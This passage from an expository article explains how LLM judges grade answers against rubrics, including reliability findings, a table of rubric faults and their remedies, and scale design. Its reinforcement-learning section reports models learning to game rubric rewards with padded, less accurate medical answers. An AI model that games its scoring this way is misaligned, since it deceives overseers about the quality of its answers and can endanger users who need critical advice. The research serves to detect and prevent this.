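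For questions with a known answer, most of a rubric's detail may be unnecessary. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that judges were as reliable with only the official answer as with the full rubric (0.89 and 0.88). Without the answer, their scores differed more from those they had given with the full rubric, though less so for judges that reasoned longer. A custom rubric also doesn't always beat a general one. In *Fig* (2026), a judge with a custom rubric gave the correct label in 44 of 57 test cases, and a generic judge in 49. The custom judge failed to answer eight cases, and the two were practically equal on the cases both answered. However, the generic judge had also received the target criteria, so this was a narrow test of what customization adds.

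Another option is to delete the disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) kept only the criteria on which judges usually agreed, and agreement with human labels on one dataset rose from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.74. The gain was much larger than Han and Kim got from rewriting, although the datasets and measures were different. But deleting criteria has the same drawback as the St. Louis group's decision to leave out flat affect. A rubric that keeps "mentions the cost of batteries" and drops "gives sound advice" may be very reliable but miss most of what the council wanted to know. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that consistent application is necessary but not sufficient for experts to endorse a criterion.

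### Training a model to satisfy a rubric

A patient has little reason to tailor symptoms to the diagnostic manual, but training constantly pushes a model to fit its rubric. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If an answer can earn points without being good, the model will tend to learn to write answers like it. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

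In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from the rubric's gaps. They trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong LLM judge. At regular intervals during training, they had three leading models recheck the criteria for which the small model had newly earned credit. On medical questions, the share of this new credit that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong one.

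The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Sometimes a criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit for some of them. Sometimes the judge treated a point as stated when the answer only implied it, and sometimes it accepted a passage on the right topic that didn't make the required point. These are observer errors, and a better judge makes fewer of them.

But a better judge solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the checkers preferred the trained model on 86 percent of prompts when they used the rubric. When the same checkers compared the answers without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9 percent penalized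 errors or unwanted material. Mahmoud and colleagues think this imbalance may explain the result, but they didn't test this by retraining with a different balance.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changed the reward but not the balance of the criteria, and found a similar decline in a small model trained on medical rubrics. The model's score on detailed criteria like those used in training rose from 27 to 32 points, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54 to 26. When told only "My baby has a fever," the model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

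The researchers traced much of the decline to adding up the rubric's points. When points are summed, a reminder to drink water can count as much as the correct decision about whether to call an ambulance, and the reminder is far easier to write. They checked this by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

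They then sorted the same criteria, with the wording unchanged, into groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score recovered nearly 40 percent, so grouping the criteria may matter less than no longer adding up their individual scores. Even the researchers' full method, which added conditions that cancel a group's credit, reached only 37 points, compared with 54 for the untrained model.

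LLMs did all this scoring, so the scores are indirect evidence of what doctors would think. The decline also wasn't universal, since judges who saw no rubric almost always preferred the model trained on a rubric for creative and other writing. Medicine may be unusual in how much can depend on a single piece of advice.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests watching for reward hacking by scoring the model repeatedly with both the training judge and a stronger one. A widening gap between their scores is a warning, since a constant difference in strictness can't make the gap grow. But if both judges use the same rubric, this check will miss anything the rubric leaves out, as Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest. *PReMISE* (2026) compared rubrics from several sources and found that high agreement between judges did not mean they were hard to fool.

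### Matching the remedy to the fault

The Philadelphia psychiatrists' complaints about unclear criteria, overly fine distinctions and forced choices all have equivalents in rubrics. The table adds some faults that rewording alone won't fix:

| Fault | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A term has several meanings | Judges cite the same passage and reach different verdicts | Have the people responsible choose a meaning and give examples |
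| Levels are too close to tell apart | Disagreements cluster between two neighboring levels | Merge the levels |
| Criteria conflict | Judges agree on each criterion but not on the overall result | State weights, or say which criteria are essential |
| Two verdicts are both reasonable | Judges accept each other's verdict as defensible | Allow "undetermined" |
| The judge lacks information | The judge can't point to evidence for its score | Supply the missing record or source |
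| The judge breaks a clear rule | The explanation contradicts the verdict | Use a better judge |
| The rubric omits something important | Scores rise while people's opinion of the answers falls | Add criteria and test them against human ratings |

Merging levels is the simplest of these. In *GANDR* (2026), which covers legal answers, two annotators gave a 5 to every answer the LLM judge had given a 4. Merging the two levels raised exact agreement to 86 percent without changing which answers passed. Some of that gain is automatic. If judges chose among five levels at random, merging two would raise chance agreement from 20 to 28 percent, so comparing kappas is safer. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) switched some criteria to yes or no because even experts had trouble separating five levels.

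Fewer levels are not always better. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the best overall agreement between people and LLMs on a scale from 0 to 5. *PersistBench* (2026) tested several scales and kept five levels for judging how serious a safety problem was, but used three where the only meaningful outcomes were failure, partial success and success.

Weights set priorities less firmly than they seem to. *ResearchRubrics* gives its mandatory criteria a weight of 4 or 5 and its optional ones at most 3, then adds up the points. A report that misses a mandatory criterion worth 5 can more than make up for it by meeting two optional ones worth 3 each. If the council won't accept a report without maintenance costs, the rubric should include a rule that any such report fails, whatever else it contains.

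An "undetermined" option helps when a judge finds two verdicts reasonable. Suppose Alder and Birch both think a sarcastic comment could count as toxic or not. If they must choose, Alder may say yes and Birch no, and they will seem to disagree when they don't. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe". In a test with five LLMs rating toxicity, the usual method, which compares judges with forced human choices, selected a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one the paper's method selected.

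*Autorubric* (2026) has a separate "skip" verdict for criteria that the judge can't assess. Distinguishing this from "undetermined" is useful because a skipped criterion needs more evidence, while an undetermined one may need a decision about the rule. Using either verdict too freely can make a judge look better than it is, as with the "undiagnosed" category in the Feighner criteria.

No definition of "accurate" will help a judge that can't look up the correct dose of a drug, just as none would have helped the customer-support judge that saw only the final reply. A judge's scores can also vary randomly from one run to the next. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that at least one in five ratings differed from the same judge's most frequent score for that response. This kind of error calls for averaging several runs rather than rewriting the rubric,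 though averaging doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time.

Sometimes a judge's error and a clumsy rubric occur together. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply doesn't ask the user for more information. In Han and Kim's preliminary checks, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply should fail because it had asked such questions, then marked the criterion as met. By the definitions used here, this was an observer error, because the criterion is clear about how to mark such a reply, though Han and Kim treat it as an ambiguity in the clause. Rewording the criterion without the negative might still prevent the error.

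It is harder to tell whether rewriting the rubric would help with the learners' essays in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison. Jev and the three LLM judges matched the human score on only 13 to 30 percent of ratings. The rubric's "native-like" top level seemed a likely cause, but a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, matched the human score on 51 percent with the same rubric text, about as often as a human rater matched the others. Decider's training may have taught it a convention that the rubric leaves out, but Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain the result.
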